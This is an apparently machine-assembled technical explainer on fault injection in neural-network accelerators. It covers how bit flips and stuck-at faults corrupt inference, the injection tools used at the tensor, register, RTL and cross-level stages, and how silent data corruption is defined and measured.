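# Fault injection in neural-network inference: measuring how many hardware faults a monitor detects

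## Neural networks on chips, and how hardware faults corrupt them

Fault injection tests a computer by deliberately introducing faults. Engineers flip a bit or hold a wire at a fixed value while a program runs, then compare its output with that of an undisturbed run. With neural networks, they measure how often a hardware fault changes the network's output and how often a monitor (software or circuitry that checks the computation for signs of errors) raises an alarm when that happens. Interpreting either measurement requires knowing what the chip is doing when the fault occurs.

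### What the chip computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers, adds up the products and passes the results on. The stored numbers are the weights, which training has fixed beforehand. The numbers that one layer passes to the next are the activations. For a single activation the arithmetic is

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

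where the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant offset and f is some simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero. Inference means running a trained network on new input in this way. Training does the same sums and then makes a second pass to adjust the weights.

Convolutional networks, which process images, slide one small set of weights across the picture. Transformers, the design behind language models, also multiply activations by other activations. The basic step in all these networks is the multiply-and-accumulate operation (MAC), which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. One layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million MACs for each token (roughly a word fragment) it processes.

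An accelerator is a chip that does many multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) at once, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, by Li, Hari and colleagues, describes the common design. The weights and inputs are stored in DRAM, the large memory outside the chip. The accelerator copies blocks of them into a global buffer on the chip, and from there into an array of processing elements, each with a multiplier, an adder and small buffers. Latches briefly hold the values as they move through the arithmetic.

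Fetching from DRAM is slow, so accelerators keep values close to the arithmetic units and reuse them many times. How much damage a bit flip does therefore depends on where it occurs. A flip in a latch at the multiplier's output corrupts one product in one sum, while a flip in a buffered weight corrupts every product the chip computes from that weight until a fresh copy overwrites it. A flip in the DRAM copy lasts until someone reloads the model.

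### What one flipped bit does

The harm a bit flip does depends mostly on which bit it hits. The 32-bit floating-point format, FP32, stores a number in base-two scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, and 23 for the mantissa, which holds the digits after a leading 1. The hardware adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so the stored value is never negative. The weight 0.2 is 1.6 × 2⁻³, so its exponent field holds 124, or 01111100 in binary.

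Flipping the first of those eight bits changes the exponent field to 11111100, which is 252, and the weight to 1.6 × 2¹²⁵, or about 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flipping the last bit of the mantissa instead changes the weight from 0.200000003 (the closest FP32 value to 0.2) to 0.199999988.

Suppose the incoming activation is 0.5 and the other terms in the sum are of ordinary size. The exponent flip makes the sum about 3.4 × 10³⁷, so large that rounding erases the other terms. The next layer multiplies this number by its weights and spreads it over its outputs. Later, values may exceed the largest number FP32 can hold, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and become infinite. Subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN ("not a number"), which marks an invalid result. The mantissa flip changes the sum by less than a hundred-millionth, about as much as ordinary rounding does.

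Even the exponent flip can be harmless. If the incoming activation is zero, the product is zero whatever the weight. If the weight was −0.2, the sum becomes hugely negative and ReLU turns it into zero. Losing that one activation may well not affect the network's result.

Most networks now run in formats smaller than FP32. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps FP32's eight exponent bits and cuts the mantissa to seven bits. FP16 uses five bits for the exponent and ten for the mantissa. INT8 stores each weight as an integer from −128 to 127, with no exponent, and a group of weights shares one scale factor. If the largest weight in the group is 1, the scale is 1/127 and the weight 0.2 becomes 25.

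| Format | Stored value nearest 0.2 | After flipping the top exponent bit (INT8: the bit worth 64) | After flipping the lowest bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.200000003 | 6.8 × 10³⁷ | 0.199999988 |
| bfloat16 | 0.2002 | 6.8 × 10³⁷ | 0.1992 |
| FP16 | 0.19995 | 13,104 | 0.20007 |
| INT8, scale 1/127 | 0.197 | 0.701 | 0.189 |

So bfloat16 has the same worst case as FP32. INT8 limits the damage. The worst single flip, in the sign bit, turns 25 into −103, which changes the weight from 0.2 to −0.81. That is a serious change, but it can't be detected from the value alone because −0.81 is a legitimate weight. The limit also applies only to the stored weight, because chips add up the INT8 products in a wider register. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a data-centre GPU in which that register has 32 bits. A flip near the top of the register changes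 the total by about a billion, while no single product of two signed INT8 numbers exceeds 16,384.

Experimental results match the arithmetic. When Li and colleagues flipped bits in an FP16 image classifier, the flips that changed its top-ranked answer were mostly in the high exponent bits, and seldom in the mantissa or the sign. In those exponent bits, flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0, as expected, since the former make a number larger and the latter shrink it towards zero.

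### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a physical disturbance or defect, an error is the wrong value it produces, and a failure is a wrong result delivered to the user. For example, a particle strikes a latch in a car's computer (fault), which makes an activation a thousand times too large (error), and the classifier reports a truck as a bird (failure). A fault may not cause an error, and an error may not cause a failure, so engineers can't infer much from a fault count about how often users get wrong results.

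Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault, or soft error, occurs once, when a high-energy particle flips a bit without damaging the chip. Soft-error rates are measured in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. According to Li and colleagues, the strictest level of the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 requires a soft-error rate below 10 FIT for the whole chip, or less than one failure per hundred million hours.

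A permanent fault is a lasting defect caused by manufacturing or wear. Engineers often model it as a wire stuck at 0 or 1. The wire's value is wrong only when the correct value is the opposite one, so even a permanent fault produces errors only for some data.

Intermittent faults lie between the two, coming and going on the same device. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes them as errors that recur under particular conditions of temperature, workload or power supply. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the production clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, by replaying the exact computation that had raised suspicion. Some GPUs produced errors on every replay, while the lowest error rate was 10⁻⁶ per cent, or one replay in a hundred million.

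Hardware can pass its tests before deployment and still prove faulty later. At ByteDance, pre-deployment testing exposed only a quarter of the faults, while 40 per cent surfaced around a year after deployment. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, found similarly irregular errors on machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. On two machines whose errors they plotted over time, most of the run was free of errors, but wrong values appeared in bursts.

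The vocabulary is not uniform across the industry. Meta (2025), for example, calls load-dependent faults "transient", which in the usage above are intermittent.

### What error-correcting codes protect

Error-correcting codes (ECC) are a well-established defence against flipped bits in memory. The hardware stores a few check bits computed from each word of data, then recomputes them when it reads the word back. If the two sets of check bits differ, at least one bit has flipped. The usual code can correct any single flipped bit in a word, because the pattern of differences identifies it, and can detect any two flipped bits.

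ECC works for memory because memory has to return exactly what it received. A multiplier returns a new number, so there is no earlier copy to check it against. If a defective multiplier computes 3 × 4 = 13, the memory stores the 13 with correct check bits, and ECC detects no error. This is why Li and colleagues remark that latches in the arithmetic circuits become the weak point once ECC covers all the buffers. The ByteDance cases support this. CPU and GPU memory there both had ECC, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that memory was not the source of the corruption, which came from the logic.

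### Sorting the outcomes

To find out what a fault did, engineers compare the faulty run with a golden run, a fault-free run of the same program on the same input. Tung and colleagues simulated a GPU gate by gate, with one wire stuck at a time, and ran small test programs on it. If a program took more than twice its normal time, they recorded a hang. If the hardware raised an exception, they recorded a detected unrecoverable error (DUE), meaning that the fault was detected but the result could not be repaired. In the remaining runs, they compared the final contents of memory with those of the golden run. If the contents matched, the fault was masked, meaning it had no effect on the output. If they differed, the fault had caused silent data corruption (SDC), a wrong output with no error signal. Real systems have one more possible outcome, in which ECC corrects the fault immediately.

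The boundaries between these categories depend slightly on what the observer checks. Tung and colleagues monitored only hardware signals, so they counted a NaN in the output as an SDC. Software that checks for NaNs would have detected it, making the same event a DUE.

Whether a fault counts as silent corruption or a crash also depends on when it is judged. In one of the ByteDance cases, a GPU wrote a wrong table of which tokens should go to which part of a model, and nothing reported an error. This was silent corruption until the program crashed a few lines of code later because two lists had different lengths. The crash naturally looked like a software bug, although the code at that point was correct.

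Whether a fault counts as masked depends on how much the output must change to count as different. For a classifier, one can compare every bit of the output or only the top label. When only the top label is compared, most faults are masked; in the vision-network studies that Li and colleagues compiled, only a small fraction of injected faults reached the output.

### Why operators started to worry

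Hochschild and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reported that some processor cores in Google's fleet occasionally returned wrong answers, even though they had passed the manufacturer's tests. This contradicts programmers' general assumption that a processor either computes correctly or stops. Google called such cores "mercurial" and gave no exact rate.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million processors at Alibaba over 32 months and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 produced silent corruption. Tests before the machines entered service caught about nine tenths of these, and routine testing later found the rest. Meta reports a higher rate of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors.

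These rates are shares of devices that are bad, and they don't measure how often a bad device errs. Larger clusters can be expected to contain more bad devices. If the rates also held for AI accelerators, a cluster of 16,000 chips would contain between six and sixteen bad ones.

Reports on training large models also describe silent data corruption (SDC). In *Gemini* (2023), Google expected SDC to disrupt training every week or two. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed six of them, or 1.4 per cent, to SDC.

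*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 interruptions, or 5.5 per cent, in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, all traced to seven machines. The later category also includes numerical problems such as NaNs, so the figures do not show a fourfold rise. The visible trace of a fault can be small. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

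Google has since begun to repeat any training step that looks suspicious and compare checksums device by device. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google replayed about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those replays, or roughly one in 6,700 of all steps, exposed real hardware corruption.

All these figures include only corruption that somebody noticed. A post on Computer Architecture Today, the blog of a professional society for chip designers, calls "measuring the SDC rate" a contradiction in terms, since silent data corruption (SDC) is by definition undetected.

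Engineers have fewer ways to notice hardware faults during inference than during training, when they can watch the loss (the running measure of the model's error) and replay a step that looks odd. In inference, normally nobody computes the answer to a user's request a second time. Meta warns that a defective device can therefore give wrong results to thousands of users, and that the corruption can get past privacy and integrity rules.

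An operator can use several kinds of monitor to detect faults in a network, but the alarms a monitor raises in service do not show how many faults it missed. Injecting faults deliberately partly solves this problem, because the people who inject them know they are there and can measure what share of the harmful ones the monitor catches. It is less clear whether the result also holds for faults that chips develop on their own.

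## Where and how a fault is injected

A fault model specifies where an injected fault is, how many bits it changes, when it begins and how long it lasts. For example, "flip one random bit of one random weight before the run and leave it flipped" is a complete fault model. Changing any of these properties can greatly change the failure rate of the same network on the same chip, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without its fault model.

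### The four choices

An engineer can inject a fault anywhere from a number in the program's memory to a single wire on the chip. The location largely determines which tools the engineer can use and how long the campaign takes.

Most campaigns change one bit per run. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator*, work out why this is reasonable for particle strikes. For a small accelerator in geostationary orbit, they estimated 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per day in each flip-flop (a circuit that holds one bit between clock ticks). If upsets are independent, their number in one clock cycle follows the Poisson distribution:

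P(k upsets) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

λ is the expected number of upsets per cycle. With 4,648 flip-flops and 100 million cycles a second, λ is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the probability of two upsets in the same cycle is about 10⁻³².

This rules out faults that coincide by chance, but not one particle flipping several neighbouring bits, and it doesn't apply to faults with a common cause, such as a supply voltage that is too low. To inject many faults at once, an engineer can set a bit error rate and flip that fraction of all the available bits. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) uses both single flips and a bit error rate.

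A transient fault in a memory cell lasts until the next write, while a permanent fault lasts for the whole campaign. *A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators* (Pappalardo, Ruospo and colleagues, 2023) specifies a permanent fault by the processing element, which of its two inputs is faulty, the bit, and whether that bit is stuck at 0 or 1. A 28 × 28 array with 16-bit inputs therefore has 50,176 possible faults.

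Timing matters most in language models, because one answer takes many passes through the network. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) presents an injector, LLMFI, that distinguishes three stages. In the prefill stage, the model reads the prompt and stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, which later passes reuse. It then generates the first token of the answer, and finally the remaining tokens one by one. If the first token is the chosen letter in a multiple-choice question, faults in later passes can't change the score, so a campaign that spreads its faults evenly over a long output will include many that have no effect on it.

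Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so two fault-free runs can differ. Huang and colleagues always took the highest-scoring token instead, so that they wouldn't mistake the effect of sampling for the effect of a fault.

### Changing numbers in the network

The simplest place to inject a fault is a tensor, the array of numbers in which a program keeps a layer's weights or activations. Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *PyTorchFI*, describe a widely used tool for doing this in PyTorch, the software library in which many researchers build and run networks. An injection into an activation goes like this:

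1. The engineer does a golden run on an image and keeps the label. Mahmoud and colleagues used only images that the network had classified correctly.
2. The engineer chooses a layer, an element and a bit. PyTorchFI has already run a dummy image through the network to record the shape of each layer's output, so it can reject locations that don't exist. If a layer's output has 64 channels of 56 × 56 values, there are 200,704 activations to choose from and, in FP32, about 6.4 million bits.
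3. PyTorchFI attaches a hook to the layer. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever the layer has finished computing, before the next layer receives the result.
4. The engineer runs the same image again. Everything up to the chosen layer is computed as before. Then the hook takes the chosen activation, say 0.2, flips its top exponent bit and puts back 6.8 × 10³⁷. The remaining layers work with that number.
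5. The engineer compares the new label with the golden one, draws another fault and repeats.

Using hooks avoids having to restructure each model, as adding an extra layer after every convolution would have required. It also avoids the separate CPU and GPU versions that changing PyTorch's own code would have needed. Hooks add very little time; Mahmoud and colleagues timed 19 networks with and without an injection, and the difference was under 10 milliseconds per inference.

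*Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) explains that a weight, unlike an activation, has its value before the run starts. PyTorchFI therefore edits the weight beforehand, without a hook, and lets the network run normally.

Weight and activation faults also differ in what one experiment measures. A corrupted weight stays corrupted for every image until someone restores it, so an engineer can draw one fault, run the whole test set and report the accuracy of a network with that fault. An activation fault affects only one input. The same element holds a different number for the next image, so flipping the same bit has a different effect. For example, the flip can turn 0 into 2 for one image and 1.5 into NaN for another. Each activation fault gives one outcome for one image, so the engineer has to average over many faults and images.

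In a language model, a weight fault is present in every forward pass, while an activation fault occurs in only one. If the activation fault doesn't change the token the model is producing, it can affect later tokens only through the key-value cache. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that weight faults did more damage in tasks with long answers.

Several other tools work on tensors:

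- Ares, by Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, in *Ares*, was an early injector built specifically for neural networks, with which they studied how accuracy depends on the fault rate.
- Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020), in *TensorFI*, inject faults into the operators of programs written in TensorFlow, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, and tried this on 12 programs.
- *MRFI* (2023) uses PyTorch hooks too, and concentrates on letting users configure experiments in fine detail without rewriting the model.
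- PyTorchALFI, the tool described in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, builds on a modified copy of PyTorchFI to run large campaigns.

All of these run at nearly the normal speed of the network, and none models the chip. A tensor doesn't record which multiplier computed each element or which elements passed through the same register. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that PyTorchFI can't capture register faults directly. An engineer can imitate these faults by flipping bits in one or more activations, but needs another source of information to determine which bits to flip.

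### Changing registers in a running GPU program

One level down, the engineer corrupts the machine instructions that carry out the network's arithmetic. A GPU program consists of kernels, which are functions that thousands of threads execute in parallel, and each thread keeps its working values in registers. NVIDIA's tool *NVBitFI* inserts its own code into the kernels while the program runs. It works without source code, so it can be used on the fast matrix routines in neural-network software, which often come without any.

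A campaign starts with a profiling run, which records the kernels that ran and the instructions they executed. The tool selects one dynamic instruction from this record. A dynamic instruction is one execution of an instruction by one thread, and a single line of a matrix routine may execute millions of times in one inference. The engineer then runs the program again, and when execution reaches the selected instruction, the inserted code flips a bit in a register and the program continues.

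*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts NVBitFI to language models. The adapted version can inject several faults in one run and restrict them to one instruction type or bit position. It flips a bit in a register that the instruction reads, while the standard tool corrupts the register the instruction has just written.

One of the traced faults was again a flip from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. This time the number was an intermediate value in the calculation of a reciprocal, not a weight or an activation, and no tensor ever contained it.

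Registers also hold memory addresses, array indices and loop counters. In another case the flip hit a register used to calculate where to store a result. The GPU wrote the correct result to the wrong place, which silently corrupted the output. If the address had fallen outside the program's memory, the GPU would have stopped the program, producing a detected unrecoverable error. Bad addresses and other illegal operands accounted for more than nine tenths of such errors. Address errors also caused 11 per cent of the 200 silent corruptions that Chai and colleagues examined.

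Tensor-level tools can't reproduce this. A hook changes a value in an array but leaves its position correct, and the network's code normally runs to the end even if the value is absurd. A campaign with PyTorchFI will therefore produce almost no crashes, however many faults it injects. This affects the denominator of the monitor's detection rate. If many real faults crash the program, the operator already knows about them, and the monitor only has to detect the rest.

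Instruction-level injection requires the actual GPU and a lot of time on it. Chai and colleagues used about 1,750 GPU-hours for the main part of their study. The method can also inject faults only into registers that instructions refer to. It can't reach the circuits that schedule threads, or the running totals inside the single instruction that modern GPUs use to multiply small matrices.

### Simulating the chip

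Engineers need a model of the chip to inject faults into hardware that instructions can't refer to. A microarchitectural simulator represents the chip's main parts, such as caches, register files and buffers, and steps through the program cycle by cycle. GPGPU-Sim is the usual choice for GPUs. Chai and colleagues rejected it for language models because it can be orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU, and because manufacturers don't publish the internal design of their latest chips, which limits such studies to old ones. These simulators also leave out much of the hardware detail. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) say in *ENFOR-SA* that the microarchitectural models of neural-network accelerators are adequate for faults in memories, but lack pipeline registers and control signals.

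A register-transfer level (RTL) description is the code from which engineers build the chip, and it specifies what every register will hold after the next clock tick. The gate level is below RTL and lists the individual logic gates and the wires between them. Tung and colleagues simulated their GPU at the gate level.

Many register-transfer studies examine the systolic array, a common accelerator layout in which processing elements form a grid and pass values to their neighbours every clock cycle. Jonckers and colleagues ran ten million simulations of small arrays, from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8, each with one bit flipped in a random flip-flop at a random cycle. They also simulated the circuits after the array, which round each 32-bit total to 8 bits and apply ReLU.

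Those circuits removed many of the errors. Rounding discards the lowest bits of the total, along with any fault confined to them, and ReLU hides a fault whenever the result is negative. The largest errors came from the 32-bit registers that hold totals, as expected given how many high bits they have. These registers also made up most of the flip-flops, so Jonckers and colleagues recommend protecting them first, even though a flip in any one of them was fairly unlikely to reach the output. They fed the arrays random numbers with roughly the statistics of a real network, so the study measures how often a flip corrupts the array's output, but not how often it changes a classification.

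The position of a fault within the array also matters, because an activation enters at one edge and passes through a whole line of elements. If it is wrong when it enters, every element in the line receives the wrong value. Jonckers and colleagues found that the registers carrying activations became more sensitive as the array grew. Pappalardo and colleagues injected stuck-at faults and found that most of the harmful ones were near the edge where values enter.

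Simulating hardware in this much detail is slow. Pappalardo and colleagues give an example with 1,000 faults and the 10,000 test images of a standard set of handwritten digits, which requires ten million runs. At one second each, which is optimistic for a hardware simulation, the runs would take about 115 days.

### Irradiating a real chip

Engineers can also cause faults physically, by putting a finished chip in a particle beam or aiming a laser at it. This needs no fault model for the chip's response, and Jonckers and colleagues call radiation tests the most realistic method. Such tests are also slow and expensive, and they come too late to change the design. The experimenter sees wrong outputs and crashes but usually can't tell which bit flipped, so a beam test measures the overall failure rate but reveals little about what caused the failures. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* (Fernandes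 dos Santos, Hari and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines beam experiments with fault simulation.

### Simulating only the part with the fault

A transient fault in an accelerator affects a tiny part of one layer's computation, so the rest of the network can run in ordinary software. Cross-level methods run only the affected part in a detailed hardware simulation, then put the corrupted result back into the network.

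Pappalardo and colleagues simulated one channel of one layer in this way. To model a permanent fault, they held a wire at 0 or 1 while simulating the first channel, then ran everything else in fault-free software. As they point out, this represents a permanent fault only if the chip uses the faulty array for the first layer alone. Otherwise, it represents a transient fault that lasts for a single layer.

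Other researchers have applied the idea to Gemmini, an open-source systolic array from the University of California, Berkeley. SiFI-AI, a 2023 tool from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, simulates one tile, a small block of the matrix multiplication. According to the chip-industry site SemiWiki, the tool ran 1.5 million injections on two image classifiers, seven times faster than an earlier method designed for GPUs. Faults in a control signal did much more harm than faults in the data registers.

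In ENFOR-SA, PyTorch runs the network until it reaches the chosen layer. The tool then passes one tile of activations and one of weights to a simulation of Gemmini's grid of processing elements, without the processor and memories around it. The tool flips one bit in one processing element at one cycle and lets the multiplication finish. It then copies the result back into the layer's output, and PyTorch runs the rest of the inference.

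Each register in the grid copies its value from a neighbour at the clock tick, so ENFOR-SA makes the flip by corrupting the neighbour just before the tick. The target copies the wrong value, the neighbour then receives its own correct one, and only the target is left with an error. An older tool, HDFIT, injects the same fault by adding code to every assignment in the hardware description, and an 8 × 8 grid has 632 assignments. Tonetto and colleagues gave both tools the same matrices and faults. The outputs were identical, and ENFOR-SA was about twice as fast.

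ENFOR-SA ran the first layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on average 569 times faster than a simulation of the complete chip. With an 8 × 8 array, the layer took 5.9 seconds instead of an hour and a quarter. Over ten networks and nearly 42 million faults, its campaigns took only 6 per cent longer than campaigns that flipped bits purely in software.

Software-only flips changed the top label in 2.98 per cent of runs on average, compared with 0.55 per cent for flips in the simulated hardware. For one small vision transformer, the figures were 9.95 and 0.91 per cent. Tonetto and colleagues attribute the gap to faults that the hardware masks before they reach any tensor.

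Even two register-transfer studies of the same accelerator can report different error rates. SiFI-AI found rates of 2 to 8 per cent for faults in the first ten layers, according to SemiWiki, whereas ENFOR-SA gives about 0.6 per cent for the same two types of network. The array sizes differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how the studies choose faults. SiFI-AI picks them under conditions meant to avoid masking, while ENFOR-SA draws them at random and spreads them evenly over all layers.

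### Deriving software faults from the design

One can also work out in advance how each hardware fault would change a tensor, and then inject only that change. Omland, Peng and colleagues, in *API-based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN-Accelerators*, do this inside the matrix-multiplication routine. The routine first computes the correct product at full speed. If a buffer would deliver a corrupted block B̃ in place of B, the program subtracts A·B from the affected part of the result and adds A·B̃. They estimate that this is about 100,000 times faster than full hardware simulation.

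*FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li) turns the same idea into a general procedure that needs only a block diagram of the accelerator and the order of its multiplications. For each flip-flop, the procedure counts how many of the layer's outputs depend on the value the flip-flop holds in a given cycle. The paper calls the maximum count the flip-flop's reuse factor.

Their test case was NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, configured with 16 multiply units side by side. In each cycle all 16 receive the same input value and multiply it by different weights. A flip in the register that supplies the input therefore corrupts 16 outputs, at the same image position in 16 neighbouring channels. A weight stays in its register for 16 cycles and serves one output in each. If the flip comes in the first cycle, all 16 outputs are wrong; if it comes in the last, only one is. The full list for a convolutional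 layer is short:

| What the flip-flop holds | Share of flip-flops | Outputs corrupted | What to inject in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input or weight on its way to on-chip memory | 7.3% | All that use the value | A bit flip in that value |
| Input between memory and multipliers | 16.2% | 16 | A bit flip in the input, for those outputs only |
| Weight between memory and multipliers | 21.6% | 1 to 16 | A bit flip in the weight, for those outputs only |
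| Running total or output | 37.9% | 1 | A bit flip in that number |
| Local control signal | 5.7% | 1 | A random value |
| Global control signal | 11.3% | Many or all | Nothing; count it as a failure |

An ordinary tensor-level campaign flips one bit of a weight or an activation. This corresponds at best to the first and fourth rows, which together account for about 45 per cent of the flip-flops.

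He and colleagues checked the list against 60,000 register-transfer injections, of which 10,028 had a visible effect. In all 8,262 cases involving data, the software model produced the same wrong outputs with the same wrong values. In the 138 local-control cases, it corrupted the right output but did not reproduce the wrong value, because it substitutes a random one. The software model ran more than 10,000 times faster than the hardware simulation.

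They calculate the chip's failure rate by multiplying the upset rate of a single flip-flop by the number of flip-flops, the probability that the affected flip-flop is in use, and the probability that the network doesn't mask the error. For Yolo, an object-detection network, the result was 9.5 FIT. The automotive limit for the whole chip is 10 FIT, and they allotted only 0.2 FIT of that to the accelerator's flip-flops, in proportion to their area.

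FIdelity also found that simple software flips underestimated the failure rate by up to 25 times, whereas Tonetto and colleagues found in ENFOR-SA that such flips overestimated the harm about fivefold. Both can be right because they cover different parts of the chip. ENFOR-SA simulates only the grid, where the hardware masks many faults. FIdelity covers the whole accelerator, including the global control signals, which contribute most of its failures and have no counterpart in a tensor. So an engineer can't correct a software-only result by a fixed factor without knowing which parts of the chip it is meant to represent.

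### A stuck control wire

Suppose an accelerator has 16 systolic arrays, and a defect in one of them leaves its output-enable wire stuck at 0. Every block of results from that array is then all zeros. Nothing crashes, because the addresses and the timing are still correct.

A wire stuck at 0 is easy to model at the register-transfer or gate level. The engineer fixes the wire at 0, and the resulting zeros appear even if nobody expected them. A microarchitectural simulator can model the fault only if its developers included the wire. A particle beam is unsuitable because it mostly causes transient upsets and nobody can aim it at one wire. A chip with the defect would show the fault's effects exactly, but not their cause.

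Cross-level tools can in principle represent a permanent fault, but they lose much of their speed. The fault affects every block that the array handles, in every layer, so the engineer can no longer simulate one block and run the rest in software. It is also hard to know which blocks the faulty array handles. Omland and colleagues calculate that four blocks of a matrix product can be assigned to 16 arrays in 43,680 ways, and that ten such products give about 10⁴⁶ possibilities. They suggest simulating a best and a worst case instead.

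NVBitFI as described above flips one bit once, so it can't reproduce this fault, and neither can a campaign of random single-bit flips, however long it runs. A modified version of NVBitFI could overwrite the result of every matrix instruction that runs on one unit. PyTorchFI can imitate the fault quite well because it can set values to zero at many locations, but someone has to supply the list of locations.

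FIdelity covers only faults that last one cycle. If the wire went wrong for a single cycle and affected a large part of the layer, FIdelity would count the fault as a failure without simulating it. That is a fair approximation for a failure rate, since only about 9.5 per cent of global control faults were masked in the register-transfer runs. But it doesn't help measure detection coverage, because there is no corrupted output to show to a monitor. This output would also be hard to catch, because ReLU routinely produces zeros, so each value in the block looks normal.

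## Which faults change the output, and what counts as a wrong output

Detection coverage is the share of output-changing faults that a monitor flags, so calculating it requires a rule for when an output counts as changed. Researchers use several rules, and the same fault can be silent data corruption (SDC) under one and masked under another.

### The rules

Li, Hari and colleagues ran one of the first fault-injection campaigns on neural-network accelerators (*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, 2017). They tested image classifiers, which give every class a confidence score, and defined the four SDC rules at the top of this table. The other rules are for object detectors and language models.

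| Rule | The fault is an SDC if |
|---|---|
| SDC-1 | The top class differs from the golden run's |
| SDC-5 | The new top class was not among the golden run's top five |
| SDC-10%, SDC-20% | The confidence score of the top class shifts by more than 10 or 20 per cent |
| Image-wise detection | The number of false or missed objects in the image changes |
| Any token | At least one token differs from the golden run's |
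| Task accuracy | The answer fails the benchmark's own test, such as matching an answer key |

Suppose a classifier scores a picture 45 per cent for "truck" and 43 per cent for "van". A fault that swaps the two scores is an SDC under SDC-1, because the top class is now "van". It is masked under SDC-5, because "van" was already in second place, and under the confidence rules, because the top score barely changes. A fault that lowers the score for "truck" from 90 to 75 per cent but leaves it the top class is masked under SDC-1 but is an SDC under SDC-10%.

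The four rules gave similar results for networks that choose among 1,000 classes. When a fault changed the top class, the new one usually came from outside the top five, and the confidence shifted by more than 20 per cent. Li and colleagues therefore mainly reported SDC-1. For networks with only ten classes, SDC-5 is a weak test because a class picked at random has an even chance of being in the top five.

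An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, so it has no single top answer to compare. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) instead judge each image as a whole, matching the boxes to the labelled objects and counting the false boxes and missed objects. If either count differs from its value in the fault-free golden run, they record a silent data corruption (SDC), unless a NaN or an infinity appeared during the faulty run, in which case they record a detected unrecoverable error (DUE).

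They proposed this because the usual score for detectors, average precision, can understate or overstate the damage. It pools the objects from all images and ranks them by confidence. Activation faults in Faster R-CNN, a detector they tested on driving scenes, changed average precision by less than 0.1 per cent, yet they corrupted 0.7 per cent of the images, and those images lost a third of their correct detections on average. Weight faults in another detector, Yolov3, lowered average precision from 89.4 to 34.4 per cent, although in one example they corrupted only 3.2 per cent of the images. These faults produced false boxes with confidence scores close to 100 per cent, which put them at the top of the ranking.

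Under the image-wise rule, a fault that removes a false object counts as an SDC even though it improves the result. Papers also differ in what they count under the same measure name. *Global Clipper* (2024) adds images with NaNs and infinities to the total, while Qutub and colleagues report them separately.

### Early results on image classifiers

Li and colleagues, who restated the 2017 results in 2025, injected single bit flips into a simulated accelerator based on Eyeriss, a published research design. They ran four networks (ConvNet, AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN) in six number formats, three floating-point and three fixed-point. They injected 3,000 random faults into each hardware component, one per run, which gave error bars of 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points.

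The number format affected the SDC rate more than the network did. The largest difference was between two 32-bit formats, one with an SDC rate 260 times the other's. The restatement describes them as floating-point, but the bit counts match its fixed-point formats, which store a number as an integer with a binary point at a set position. One format has 21 bits before the point and the other has five, so flipping the highest of these bits changes the value by about a million in the first and by 16 in the second.

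The same explanation covers the high exponent bits of floating-point formats. To test it more directly, Li and colleagues compared activations in AlexNet before and after a fault. Harmful faults usually moved a value far from its correct one, and harmless faults rarely did. The paper describes the figures as more than 80 per cent and 2 per cent of all large deviations, which can't be right because the harmful and harmless shares would have to add up to 100 per cent. The figures make sense as the percentages of harmful faults and of harmless faults that involved a large deviation. This pattern led Li and colleagues to their range-based detector.

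Later researchers measured how often a low-level fault reaches the output of newer networks, and Li and colleagues compiled their estimates. These range from 0.09 to 1.6 per cent, apart from one driving study that gives no number. The highest estimate is for NiN in FP32; in FP16 the rate is 0.28 per cent. The rate is 0.25 per cent for ResNet-50 in INT8 and about 0.1 per cent for two networks that steer a car. The studies injected faults at different levels, some in flip-flops and others in activations, so small differences between the networks mean little.

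A chip's failure rate depends on both how often faults occur and how likely each fault is to cause a wrong output, so a chip can be unsafe even if that likelihood is low. When Li and colleagues multiplied the fault rate by this probability, the resulting failure rates for accelerators of the time exceeded those that safety standards suggest.

### How networks absorb errors

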